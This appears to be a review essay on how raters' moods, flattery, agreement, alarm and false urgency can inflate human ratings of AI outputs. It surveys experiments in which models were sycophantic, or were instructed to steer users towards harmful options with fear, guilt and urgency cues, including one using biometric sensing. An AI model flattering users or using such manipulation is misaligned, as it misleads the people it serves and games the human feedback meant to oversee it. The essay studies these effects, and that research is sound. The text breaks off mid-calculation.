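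There are good reasons to doubt consistency for moods. Schwarz and Clore's first experiments showed that people discount a low mood when they have noticed an irrelevant cause for it, such as rain. A comedy shown five minutes before the task is very noticeable, so a rater may discount the cheerfulness it produced but still count the pleasure of a compliment, because that pleasure seems to be about the review. If b were 0.1 for the comedy and 0.8 for the compliment, the test would understate the danger by a factor of eight. The test could also overstate the danger if raters recognise flattery and discount the pleasure it gives them, but don't notice the background music used to change their mood.

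A method for changing people's mood can change other things too. Schwarz and Clore asked people to recall happy or sad life events, which changed their mood but also brought those memories to mind. They chose this method deliberately, to give every advantage to a rival theory that moods affect judgments by bringing up such memories, before testing whether the feeling itself mattered. Letting people blame the room for their mood then separated the feeling from the memories, because it left the memories untouched. Without a similar check, a tester who uses recalled events to vary the mood of people rating AI outputs won't know whether the mood or the memories changed the scores.

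It also matters which feeling the outside event produces. Amusement at a film and pride in one's essay are both pleasant, but only the pride is about the essay. Västfjäll and colleagues cite a study in which sadness and disgust, both unpleasant, had different effects on people's tendency to value things more because they own them. If two unpleasant feelings can affect the same judgment differently, a sad film is a poor substitute for a false report of an intruder.

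Imai and colleagues discuss a case in which consistency is more plausible. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Daria Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to reduce activity in part of the responders' brains and recorded which offers they accepted. Everyone wore the same apparatus, and nobody knew whether they were actually receiving the stimulation. Testers have no way to change a rater's mood that is as hard for the rater to notice.

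In the brain experiment, the stimulation had a larger effect on responses to unfair offers than on responses to fair ones, so the offer and the brain activity evidently interacted. Imai and colleagues point out that this result does not by itself show that unfair offers work by changing activity in that region. The same objection applies to the advertising experiment with arousing music. The music amplified the effect of the advertisements, so arousal matters to the verdict, but an advertisement could work through some route other than arousal and still have its effect amplified by it.

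### Measuring both links

A tester might reply that the missing quantity is easy to get by asking raters how they feel after reading each review, which gives g, and multiplying g by the b from the comedy experiment.

Multiplying g by b works in the model because every rater in it is the same. Real raters differ, so multiplying their average g by their average b can give the wrong average influence. Suppose praise raises the mood of half the raters by 2 units (g), and each unit adds 1.6 points to their scores (b). For the other half, praise doesn't affect mood and mood doesn't affect scores. The average g is 1 and the average b is 0.8, which gives an influence of 0.8 points. The true average is 1.6 points, twice as much, because the raters whose moods respond to praise are also the ones whose moods affect their scores.

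The answer can even have the wrong sign. Imai (2022), in *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms*, gives a case in which the treatment raises the mediator by 0.2 on average and the mediator raises the outcome by 0.2 on average, yet the indirect effect is −0.2. Ten imaginary raters, who each either approve a review or don't, are enough to produce this result. Praise doesn't affect the mood of six of them, but a good mood makes them approve. Praise improves the mood of three others, but a good mood makes them disapprove, perhaps because they distrust it and overcorrect. Praise worsens the mood of the tenth, who also disapproves when in a good mood. Praise therefore improves three raters' moods and worsens one, a net gain of two in ten. A good mood makes six raters approve and four disapprove, also a net gain of two in ten. But through its effect on mood, praise loses three approvals and gains one,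 a net loss of two in ten.

Those ten raters are contrived. The half who are easily pleased and easily swayed seem much more likely to exist. When raters respond in roughly the same way, multiplying the two links should give a fair estimate, so the calculation is worth doing as long as nobody mistakes it for a measurement.

Recording raters' moods instead of inducing them with comedy is no better. Imai and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Ted Brader and colleagues gave people news stories about immigration that varied in tone and in the ethnicity of the immigrant pictured. Negative stories with a picture of a Latino man produced the most anxiety and the most opposition to immigration. This suggests that the stories worked through anxiety but doesn't establish it, because the researchers randomised the stories, not the anxiety, and people who become anxious easily may differ in other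 ways that affect their views on immigration. Imai and colleagues prove that when the mediator, such as anxiety, and the outcome are both yes-or-no variables, an experiment that randomises only the treatment cannot establish even the direction of the indirect effect without further assumptions. Similarly, if people rating an AI's outputs gave higher scores when they felt flattered, it would be a mistake to conclude that the flattery raised the scores. Those people may have written better essays, or they may be generous with both scores and compliments.

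A few years earlier, in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) had given social psychologists a similar warning. They welcomed the move from measuring mediators to manipulating them, but argued that even experiments cannot remove some threats to valid inference that arise mainly when researchers study how an effect comes about.

### The case for the test

A strong reply is that an output's influence through mood is b·g, so if b is zero, g doesn't matter. When raters' moods don't affect their verdicts, even lavish flattery can't change a score by changing their mood. A tester who could show that b is zero would rule out this route for every output, including those no model has written yet. Experiments on particular flattering reviews can't establish anything so general.

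A result close to zero can still be useful. Suppose the tester shows that a one-unit change in mood moves the verdict by at most 0.1 points in either direction, and that no output moves mood by more than 2 units. Then mood can raise or lower the verdict by at most 0.2 points, which isn't enough to put the flattering review, with a quality of 5, ahead of the plain one, with a quality of 6.

An experiment can support such a conclusion only if it varies the right kind of state. The second advertising experiment found no effect of pleasantness but a clear effect of arousal in the same students, so a null result for mood doesn't rule out an effect of alarm, still less one of hurry. It also doesn't rule out an effect of liking the source of a compliment, because watching a comedy doesn't produce that liking.

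The outside event should also affect raters' moods at least as strongly as the most powerful outputs do. Västfjäll and colleagues mention a proposal that mood affects judgments only once it is noticeable enough to pass some threshold. If that is right, a mildly amusing film could leave scores unchanged while a page of enthusiastic praise for the rater's rare talent raised them by a point. Choosing a strong enough event again requires the tester to measure how the outputs affect people.

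Studies also need precision, which small ones often lack. The first advertising experiment had 20 students in each group, and its reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.6 points either way on the effect of the music. The music appeared to have no effect on the rating for the smiling family, but that result is compatible with anything from pleasant music lowering the rating by 0.8 points to raising it by 0.4. The effect the researchers detected for the couple out walking was only 0.5 points, so the experiment could not easily distinguish no effect for the family from an effect nearly the same as the couple's.

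An output that strongly affects its readers can overwhelm the outside mood, which makes a null result hard to interpret. The tester would do better to start with neutral outputs, where the outside mood can still affect ratings. But applying the results to flattery then requires assuming that raters who ignore their mood when judging a neutral review will also ignore it when the review is about how gifted they are. Testing a range of outputs, from neutral to mildly complimentary, would show whether b changes as the praise gets stronger, and asking raters how they feel after reading would show how much praise it takes to displace the outside mood.

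Ruling out a route is probably most feasible for narrow questions. A rater can check whether a command deletes a particular table, for example, and a developer might well find that mood hardly affects the answer. "Which reply do you prefer?" leaves much more room for feeling, as the difference between "I like the ad" and "The ad is good" suggests. The test could help a developer choose better questions, or notice that raters are unusually susceptible at the end of a shift, even if it never identifies a flattering output. The audit that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose is a test of this kind because it looks for preferences that drift with working conditions, which belong to E.

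A large effect of mood is harder to act on. The developer learns that these raters would reward flattery if they got any, but not how much they have been getting. To find that out, the developer has to change the output itself or find a way to hold the raters' state constant while they read.

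## Experiments on flattery and agreement

Many researchers have changed the output itself, randomly assigning people to either a flattering or agreeable AI or a different one, then comparing the ratings. Because the assignment is random, a difference in ratings larger than chance would produce shows that the output caused it. But that difference is the output's whole effect. With the two invented essay reviews, such an experiment would measure the flattering review's 0.6-point lead, but not how much of that lead came from mood.

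### Computers that flatter

In 1997 B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or plain feedback. The flattered participants knew that the praise had nothing to do with their performance, but they still felt better than the people who got plain feedback, thought they had performed better, and rated both the interaction and the computer more highly. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a review of flattery by people and machines, likewise concludes that computer flattery improves people's mood and evaluations even when they recognise it as insincere.

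Fogg and Nass's 1997 design weakens the rival explanation that people rate a flattering review highly because they take its praise as evidence. A student who trusts an AI's review may take its praise as evidence that the essay is good, and so reasonably conclude that the review was accurate in finding few faults. Fogg and Nass's participants had no such reason, because they knew the praise was empty, although they did report better performance, so some may have half believed it. The experiment also recorded mood, which most later experiments do not, but it did not vary mood separately, so it can't show that feeling better caused the higher ratings.

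In 2010, Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta studied flattery from marketers who had an obvious motive for it. People discounted the compliments when they gave their considered opinion, but they also kept a favourable gut reaction, which had more influence afterwards. A rater working quickly through a long queue of AI outputs may record something closer to the gut reaction.

### Taking the user's side

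A model can please people by taking their side in a quarrel, even if it never compliments them. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested this in three experiments on 2,405 people in the United States. The final version of their paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, appeared in *Science* in March 2026.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined being the poster in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had voted that the poster behaved badly. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed the poster's actions or agreed with the voters. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a model that either took their side or didn't. The table shows how much the affirming replies changed people's answers, in points on seven-point scales.

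| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, author varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning to the adviser | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

The increase in perceived quality was 9 to 15 per cent. The October 2025 version included only the first and third experiments, with 1,604 people, and the increase was 9 per cent in both. In those two experiments, people also trusted the affirming model 6 to 9 per cent more and were about 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

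The third row could explain the first without any change in the raters' mood. People who finish a conversation convinced that they behaved well will think that a reply which told them so was correct and that one which told them the opposite was mistaken, so they will score the reply that agreed with them higher. Because their conviction came from the reply, the score is still a poor guide to its quality, but a developer who kept every rater's mood steady would get the same inflated score.

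In the first experiment, half the replies had a warm, human tone and the other half a flat, machine-like one. Tone had no significant effect on the quality ratings, which is evidence against the idea that friendliness alone raises scores. It is weaker evidence against the idea that pleasure in general raises them, because people may enjoy being told they were right, whatever the tone. The main results also include no measure of mood, so they don't show whether the warm replies pleased anyone.

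In the second experiment, the researchers used the machine-like replies and told some participants that another person had written them. This raised quality ratings of the same text by 0.64 points, as much as affirmation had in the first experiment. Affirmation made participants surer of themselves whether they thought a person or a machine had written the reply, and it influenced them more if they thought the author was objective. Cheng and colleagues also found that participants often described the affirming models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". These participants seem to have treated agreement as an impartial judgement, and therefore as evidence that they were right. But approval is also more enjoyable when it comes from someone whose judgement one respects, so pleasure may also have played a part.

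Affirmation raised quality ratings less in the live experiment, where participants discussed their own conflicts, than in either experiment with imagined conflicts. The opposite would be expected if affirmation worked mainly by pleasing the rater. The comparison is loose, because the live participants had a much longer conversation and brought disputes in which no forum had voted against them.

### A reward for agreement or a penalty for criticism

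An affirming reply can outscore a disapproving one because the first pleases people or because the second annoys them. Cheng and colleagues could not separate these two effects because they had no neutral comparison. They found that people often read supposedly neutral replies as implicit approval.

Naveed and Fain, who tested whether a user's remarks influence AI reviewers, also studied how people rate assistants that are more or less sycophantic. Each of 200 people talked with one of four versions of the same model about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become the standard. The researchers instructed the objective version to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. They instructed two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic and gave the fourth no special instructions.

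On five-point scales, people rated the objective version about 0.8 points lower than the uninstructed one for respect, 0.6 lower for satisfaction and 0.5 lower for trust. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the uninstructed one on any of these.

This looks like a penalty for criticism with no reward for flattery, but the uninstructed version already tended to agree with users. On benchmark questions with two possible answers, it gave the one that matched the user's stated view 72 to 80 per cent of the time, whereas an impartial model would average about 50. It may therefore already have gained most of the satisfaction that agreement can bring. Its average satisfaction score was 4.41 out of 5, which left the more sycophantic versions little room to score higher. The study could also have missed a small reward, since the margins of error on the differences it reports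 are between 0.25 and 0.3 points.

When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right answer on 82 per cent of questions and the strongly sycophantic version on 9 per cent. The people in the discussion study saw none of this, so they weren't knowingly choosing an unreliable assistant, but a developer could not have detected the unreliability from their ratings.

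Naveed and Fain caution that their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how much it agreed. People may have disliked the disagreement itself or the way the objective version expressed it. They may also have disliked losing confidence in their opinions, which happened in 14 per cent of discussions with the objective version and 4 per cent with the uninstructed one. However, the drop in confidence does not show whether their mood worsened.

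In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built a more neutral comparison. They had GPT-4o draft each neutral reply without telling it what stance to take, then removed any validating language in a second pass, because language models lean towards sycophancy by default. In one of their five studies, 391 people sought advice on a personal situation from either this neutral AI or a sycophantic one, then rated the support they received.

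People rated the sycophantic AI 0.73 standard deviations higher for esteem support (recognition of their strengths) and 0.54 higher for emotional support. If ratings are bell-shaped, a gap of 0.73 means that a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic AI would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the other AI about 70 per cent of the time. For informational support (practical advice and new perspectives), the gap was 0.07, which could easily be due to chance.

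Agreement therefore has an advantage over neutrality, at least in how supported people feel, but these users did not think they had received better advice. Ratings of the advice alone would have been about the same for the two models, while ratings of the whole conversation would also have reflected how supported users felt. This resembles the distinction between "I like the ad" and "The ad is good" in the advertising experiments.

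Another study in the series used a method similar to preference labelling. Ibrahim and colleagues gave 500 people a short conversation with each of three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and asked which they would most like to continue with. They chose the sycophantic AI 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected from random choice. The people who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their AI understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

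A reward model trained on those choices would learn, in part, to predict what makes people feel understood. Someone who brings a personal problem to an AI may reasonably want to feel understood, but the researchers had instructed this AI to support whatever view the user held, so it would have made people feel just as understood when they were wrong. The reasons people gave for their choices are also self-reported, and people do not always know why they chose something.

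### When the praise becomes obvious

More validation does not always bring a higher rating. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Dian Yu and Pei-Luen Patrick Rau analysed 1,003 questionnaires about written conflicts at work and in private life. Each conflict was followed by an AI reply with one of five levels of validation: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic, or "hyper-sycophantic", meaning it glorified the user's point of view.

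Trust in the AI and its perceived competence rose from critical replies to neutral or affirmative ones, then fell once the replies became sycophantic. The fall was clearest for conflicts at work. An experimenter who compared only critical and affirmative replies would therefore conclude that validation builds trust, but comparing only affirmative and hyper-sycophantic replies would suggest that it reduces trust. Most of the other experiments compare only two or three levels of validation, so their results depend on which levels they use.

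This may explain why Cheng and colleagues found higher trust in sycophantic replies and Yu and Rau found lower trust. Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with outright disapproval, the low end of Yu and Rau's scale. In their live experiment, they also made sure the affirming model endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, which is much less conspicuous than glorifying someone's conduct in a dispute about a work deadline.

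Yu and Rau's questionnaire may have made the fall steeper, because participants rated their trust alongside statements such as "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective". Those statements suggest a reason to discount a pleasant reaction, as the caller's question about the weather did in Schwarz and Clore's telephone study. A person who clicks a thumbs-up in an ordinary chat sees no such statements. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) suggests that people may also notice flattery without resisting it.

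Yu and Rau did not measure people's mood, so the curve fits several accounts of how the praise affected it. People may have stopped enjoying the praise when it became extreme. Or they may have enjoyed it but also thought less of the AI's judgment, which mattered more when they rated its competence. In that case, flattery would still be working through pleasure, but the ratings would not show it.

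### Validation with and without facts

Agreement about politics seems harder to recognise than praise. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people talk to chatbots about subjects such as gun control, abortion and immigration. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the reverse. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the disagreeable ones highly biased. A list of arguments for gun control probably looks fair to someone who already favours it.

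The third experiment, with 1,183 people, comes closest to separating the effect of facts from the effect of validation or disagreement. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the researchers used two versions of both the sycophantic and the disagreeable chatbots. One version supplied facts about the topic, while the other only validated the person or disagreed with them.

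One-sided facts were mainly responsible for the changes in extremity and certainty, whereas validation was responsible for how much people enjoyed the conversation. So if a rater has to say whether the chatbot's claims about gun control are accurate, the facts it left out are mostly what could mislead them. Validation is mostly what could sway their answer when they are asked how much they enjoyed the conversation or whether they would like another.

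Rathje and colleagues' results also suggest that persuasion only partly explains the quality ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, because people can enjoy an AI's output more even when it doesn't change their minds. Rathje and colleagues assigned the facts and the validation separately, so their results are stronger evidence about causes than a correlation between enjoyment and ratings would be. The results show which part of the output people enjoyed, but not whether that enjoyment raised their opinion of the output's quality.

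### Measuring the feeling

A *mediation analysis* addresses that question by estimating how much of an output's effect is associated with a change in an intermediate factor, such as mood. Ibrahim and colleagues ran one in their longest study, in which 1,364 people were either in a no-AI group or had twelve conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI. All the conversations were about personal matters such as careers, habits and friendships. Each week, participants reported how inclined they were to take such matters to their AI and, separately, to people close to them.

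People were generally more inclined to ask friends and family than the AI, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. Positive feeling accounted for 34 per cent of that difference (0.13 points), feeling understood by the AI for 59 per cent, and finding the conversations helpful for 48 per cent. Greater certainty did not explain the difference.

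The three shares add up to 141 per cent, so they can't be separate portions of one effect. People who feel understood by an AI probably also feel better and find the conversation more helpful, and each measure's share includes whatever it has in common with the other two. Positive feeling might account for a third of the effect, or it might account for very little and merely accompany feeling understood. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.26 points.

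The researchers assigned the AIs at random but did not randomly assign the feelings, so the objection that Imai and colleagues raised to the immigration study applies here too. The study also measured whether participants preferred an AI to their friends, which differs from how they would score a single output. Still, it provides direct evidence that a pleasant feeling accompanies part of sycophancy's appeal, and the other recent experiments described here report nothing comparable.

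A study of how people rate AI outputs would do better to ask about their mood after they read the output and before they score it, because someone who has just given a high score may report a mood to match. It would also ask whether they believe the output, how competent the AI seems, and how highly they now think of their own essay or conduct. Any of these, rather than pleasure, could explain a high rating, and a single overall rating does not separate them.

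Suppose flattery raises the average score for an essay review by 0.6 points (an invented figure). If the flattery left every rater's mood unchanged, pleasure could not have caused the increase. If mood rose, the researchers can compare raters in equally good moods. If those who read the flattering review still score it 0.6 points higher, pleasure probably contributes little. If the gap shrinks to 0.2, pleasure may explain the other 0.4 points, but so may anything that tends to come with it, such as liking the AI or believing the compliment.

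Asking about mood could also change the result. Raters who have just said that a review put them in a good mood may notice that this is no reason to give it a five, and hold back. To deal with this, the researchers could ask only a random half of the raters about their mood. If flattery raised scores less in that half, this would be some evidence that good mood had been raising scores, although the question might also make raters suspicious of the praise.

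## Experiments on alarm, guilt and urgency

Alarm and urgency may raise an output's score by making raters miss errors that would have lowered it. To study this, researchers need outputs with known flaws, so they can count how many flaws raters find as well as ask them how good the outputs seem.

### Emotional wording and missed errors

Chen and colleagues experimented with 200 short arguments from educational websites about logical fallacies. Each contained one of five fallacies, such as reasoning in a circle, attacking the speaker or generalising from a single case. Four language models rewrote the arguments to provoke anger, disgust, fear, enjoyment, sadness or surprise. Some rewrites added a sentence with a personal story or an imagined scene, while others changed only a few words. One of these inserted "sadly", "heartbreakingly" and "tragically" into an argument that being overweight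 shortens people's lives because it is unhealthy.

Three people judged each of the 200 originals and 800 emotional versions. They said which fallacy the argument contained, if any, rated how convincing it was from 1 to 5, and chose the emotion they felt most strongly.

The comparison is fair only if the rewriting added emotion and left the logic alone, so the researchers first checked a sample of rewrites from eight models. They report that emotional appeal increased in 94 per cent of cases, but these cases are averages for each combination of model and technique (30 of 32), not individual arguments. They also report that the reasoning survived in 89 per cent of cases. That figure includes a fourth technique, vivid language, which they later dropped because it preserved the reasoning only 74 per cent of the time. The three techniques they kept preserved it 87 to 99 per cent of the time.

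The models were much worse at evoking a particular emotion. According to the paper's summary, people identified a different emotion from the intended one, or none, in 74 per cent of cases. The experiment can therefore show the effect of emotional wording in general, but not the effect of model outputs meant to frighten people.

Readers judged whether each argument contained a fallacy, and all of the arguments did. They answered "yes" for about 91 per cent of the originals and about 86 per cent of the emotional versions, a relative fall of 5.5 per cent.

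They had more trouble naming the fallacy. Chen and colleagues measured this with the *F1 score*, which combines two quantities. For circular reasoning, *precision* is the share of arguments labelled circular that really are circular, and *recall* is the share of circular arguments that readers label correctly. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a set of arguments includes 40 circular ones, and readers label 50 arguments circular, 30 of them correctly. Precision is 30/50, or 0.6, recall is 30/40, or 0.75, and F1, which combines the two, is about 0.67. A perfect reader would score 1. In the experiment, readers' average F1 across the types of fallacy was 0.563 on the original arguments and about 0.48 on the emotional ones, a relative fall of 14.5 per cent.

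Readers tended to do better when the models had added more words, which counts against the idea that longer texts are harder to check. Chen and colleagues suggest that an extra sentence leaves the faulty argument intact and easy to find, while loaded words get mixed into it. That is plausible, but it also means that the wording could hide a fallacy even from a reader who feels no emotion. Rewrites with an equal number of unemotional words would have helped to separate the effect of emotion from the effect of wording.

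### Worse checking, similar scores

Readers found fewer fallacies in the emotional versions but rated them only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing than the originals. This seems odd because readers who found no fallacy in an argument rated it about one standard deviation more convincing than readers who found one.

With emotional wording, people missed the fallacies in about five more arguments in every hundred. If each of those arguments became one standard deviation more convincing, the average would rise by about 0.05 standard deviations, close to what the researchers found. Missed fallacies could therefore explain the whole increase, without emotion separately making arguments more convincing. This assumes that missing a fallacy makes an argument more convincing, but people may also overlook fallacies in arguments they already agree with.

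A developer who looked only at average scores would hardly notice that reviewers had become worse at finding errors. That could matter a great deal if a report on a home network wrongly claimed that an intruder had got in and the reviewer missed the error.

The small effect on convincingness may not carry over to ordinary reading. Readers in the experiment knew they were looking for fallacies, had taken a short quiz on them, and gave the lowest rating 59 per cent of the time. Someone who asks an AI model about strange network traffic has had no such preparation and may not be looking for bad reasoning.

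The experiment also included no sound arguments. Emotional wording may have made readers worse at telling good reasoning from bad, or just less willing to call anything fallacious. In the second case, they would also have wrongly called fewer sound arguments fallacious, and their judgment would not have become worse overall. The fall in F1 suggests some real confusion between types of fallacy, but only a test with both sound and unsound arguments could settle which explanation is right.

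### What the readers felt

The paper refers to readers' "perceived" emotions, but the question asked which emotion they felt most strongly. The answers are therefore reports of the readers' own feelings, which is what a study of rater state needs. (In the earlier check on the rewrites, people had instead said which emotion each text was trying to evoke.)

Those reports only weakly support the idea that emotion caused the errors. About half the arguments received no emotion label. Three readers of the same argument agreed about their feelings barely more often than chance, with an average kappa of 0.08 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

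Readers had an F1 score of 0.283 when they reported fear, 0.337 when they reported sadness, 0.437 when they reported no emotion, and 0.528 when they reported enjoyment, although the difference between enjoyment and no emotion could easily be due to chance. The low score for fear fits the idea that alarm makes raters check less well. The score for enjoyment does not support the worry, based on mood experiments, that pleasant feelings make people careless.

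But the researchers did not assign these feelings. A reader who misses the flaw in a bad argument that mobile phones will soon kill someone may well be frightened, while one who spots it has less cause for fear. Fear would then be associated with missed fallacies even if it didn't affect anyone's reasoning.

Fear, sadness and enjoyment were associated with higher convincingness ratings, while anger and disgust were associated with lower ones. An experiment that treats all emotional outputs as one group could therefore find almost no effect, because higher ratings for frightening reports might cancel out lower ratings for reports that anger the reader.

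### Fear and guilt in conversation

An AI model in a conversation can make several attempts to sway someone, rather than the single attempt in a short written argument. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Each participant considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns, and the rest read cards with one-sided arguments.

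The researchers always gave the model a side to promote. In one condition, they told it to use specific manipulative cues. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. They looked for eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency or scarcity, false promises, pressure to conform, turning people against another group, raising doubts about the people and institutions around the user, and raising doubts about the user's own perception.

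In the policy conversations, at least one of these cues appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model was instructed to use them and in 8.8 per cent when it was given only the goal. The table shows how many people then moved towards the side that the model or the cards promoted.

| | Told to use cues | Given only the goal | One-sided cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
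| Policy: became firmer | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: would sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: would donate | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: became firmer | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: became firmer | 59% | 50% | 58% |

On policy, the model used cues in more than three times as many replies but was not significantly more successful on any of the four measures. The cues may still have helped, since the figures for people who changed sides are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 9. But most of the model's advantage over the cards appeared without the extra cues.

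In finance and health, the model instructed to use cues did significantly better on three of the four measures of belief shown in the table. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear how often the model used them in these two subjects. They also told the goal-only model not to deceive, but the paper describes no such instruction for the other model. Some of that model's extra influence could therefore have come from false claims about a supplement, which can mislead people without stirring their emotions.

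### Which cues went with success

Akbulut and colleagues also compared policy conversations that contained a particular cue with those that did not. People were less likely to move towards the model's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it turned them against another group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. The researchers don't mention false urgency when reporting these results, and they analysed only cues with more than 150 observations.

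The association between fear and failed persuasion does not show that fear makes people harder to persuade. If a model tries to frighten only people who have already rejected its ordinary arguments, fear will be associated with failure even if it wins over a few of them. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, which makes it more likely that some of the associations are due to chance. Testing the effect of fear would require an experiment that chose at random who received the frightening reply.

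Appeals to fear are hard to count. The study defines an appeal to fear as one that exaggerates a real danger or invents one, so an accurate warning does not qualify. The researchers used an AI model to count them. It was about 95 per cent accurate on clear examples, but only 57 per cent accurate on a harder set of mostly borderline cases. On a small sample of those, it agreed only weakly with outside experts, scoring 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The figures of 30.3 and 8.8 per cent are therefore approximate, although the gap between them is large.

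### How people rated the manipulative model

After the conversation, participants rated the model on several five-point scales. These ratings are closer than changes of opinion to the judgments that developers collect.

On policy, the average helpfulness rating was 4.25 when the model had only the goal and 4.24 when it also had instructions to use cues. The average enjoyment ratings were 4.08 and 4.09. Training on either rating would have neither encouraged nor discouraged the use of fear and guilt.

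Ratings did differ on one question. People rated the model 3.70 for giving a balanced and objective perspective when it had only the goal, and 3.50 when it had instructions to use cues. With about 1,200 people in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Asking about balance thus revealed a difference that asking about general helpfulness did not, though 3.50 is still a generous score for a model that was secretly arguing for one side.

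Ratings were equally uninformative in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial with 233 people. Participants rated four ways of dealing with a hypothetical purchase or an emotional problem, discussed them with GPT-4o, and then rated them again. One option was best for them and three were harmful. The researchers instructed one version of the model to help, gave a second the hidden aim of steering people towards a harmful option, and gave a third the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

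In the purchasing scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 28.3 per cent of cases with the helpful version, 61.4 per cent with the hidden aim alone and 59.6 per cent with the tactics added. For emotional problems, the figures were 12.8, 42.3 and 41.5 per cent. (The purchase figures are from the results section and its detailed table; those in the abstract differ slightly.) Participants nonetheless rated all three versions as similarly sound and informative.

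The list of tactics added nothing measurable, but this is weak evidence about alarm or guilt because the model rarely used either. Its most common tactic was making people feel good, which accounted for 30 per cent of its replies about purchases and 46 per cent of those about emotional problems. Guilt trips made up 2.4 and 5.1 per cent respectively, and urgency 3.0 and 0.3 per cent. The version without the list could also devise its own tactics, so the experiment didn't compare tactics with plain argument.

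The tactics may even have made the model's hidden aim easier to detect. In the purchasing scenarios, 29 per cent of people who interacted with the version that used tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13 per cent of those whose version had only the hidden aim. However, each group had about 38 people, and nobody asked them directly whether they were suspicious.

### A chatbot that reads the user's body

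An appeal to fear might work better on someone who is already tense, and a model that could detect tension could time its appeals accordingly. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Sensed but Not Told*. Twenty-four people wore virtual-reality headsets that recorded their heart rate and pupil size while GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions they held. The chatbot received these measurements in only some of the conversations, although the headset was the same in all of them.

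Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 2.33 out of 7 without it and 3.75 with it, a gain of 1.42 points (margin of error 0.66 to 2.17). Over the whole study, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 53 per cent of conversations with sensing and 26 per cent of those without it.

This change in rating is much larger than the one emotional wording produced in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but the measurements may not have caused it. In the sensing conversations, the chatbot also had instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. Wei and colleagues removed both the measurements and the instructions from the other conversations, so their experiment shows only the combined effect.

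In an earlier check by the same team, four judges compared sample replies. They saw signs of adaptation to emotion in nearly all cases when the chatbot had both measurements and instructions, in 15 per cent with the instructions alone and in 3 per cent with the measurements alone. The measurements evidently helped to change the replies, but that doesn't mean the chatbot read them correctly. It might have adopted the same tone and been just as persuasive if it had received somebody else's heart rate. A control of this kind would show whether the match between the person and the reply mattered.

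The dialogue records suggest a simpler explanation. With sensing on, 68 per cent of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 92 per cent with sensing off. The chatbot made more statements with sensing on, and people may find a confident opponent more persuasive even if it has no information about them.

Participants did not report feeling more aroused in the sensing conversations, nor did they rate their feelings as more or less pleasant. Their negative feelings were slightly stronger, at the edge of statistical significance. With only 24 people, the study could have missed modest changes. Participants also described their feelings after a conversation of six to eight minutes, by which time brief alarm might have passed. The study therefore offers no good evidence that the chatbot persuaded people by changing how they felt.

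Halfway through, the experimenter told participants about the sensing. The advantage in persuasiveness then shrank to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance. The disclosure may have caused this drop, but it always came before the third conversation, so tiredness or familiarity could also have contributed. Participants' opinions moved about as much after the disclosure as before it.

### A time limit and a claimed deadline

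Experimenters can easily create time pressure by putting a clock on the screen and giving people 20 seconds to answer. An AI output that claims there is a deadline is different, because the reader still has as much time as before and must decide whether to use it.

Suppose someone who reads a request for 60 seconds has an 80 per cent chance of noticing a dangerous command, and someone who reads it for 20 seconds has a 50 per cent chance. An experimenter who cuts everyone's reading time from 60 seconds to 20 would see detection fall by 30 percentage points.

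Now suppose an agent writes that its maintenance window is about to close. If half the users believe it and read for 20 seconds, while the other half ignore it and read for 60, detection becomes

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 80% = 65%.

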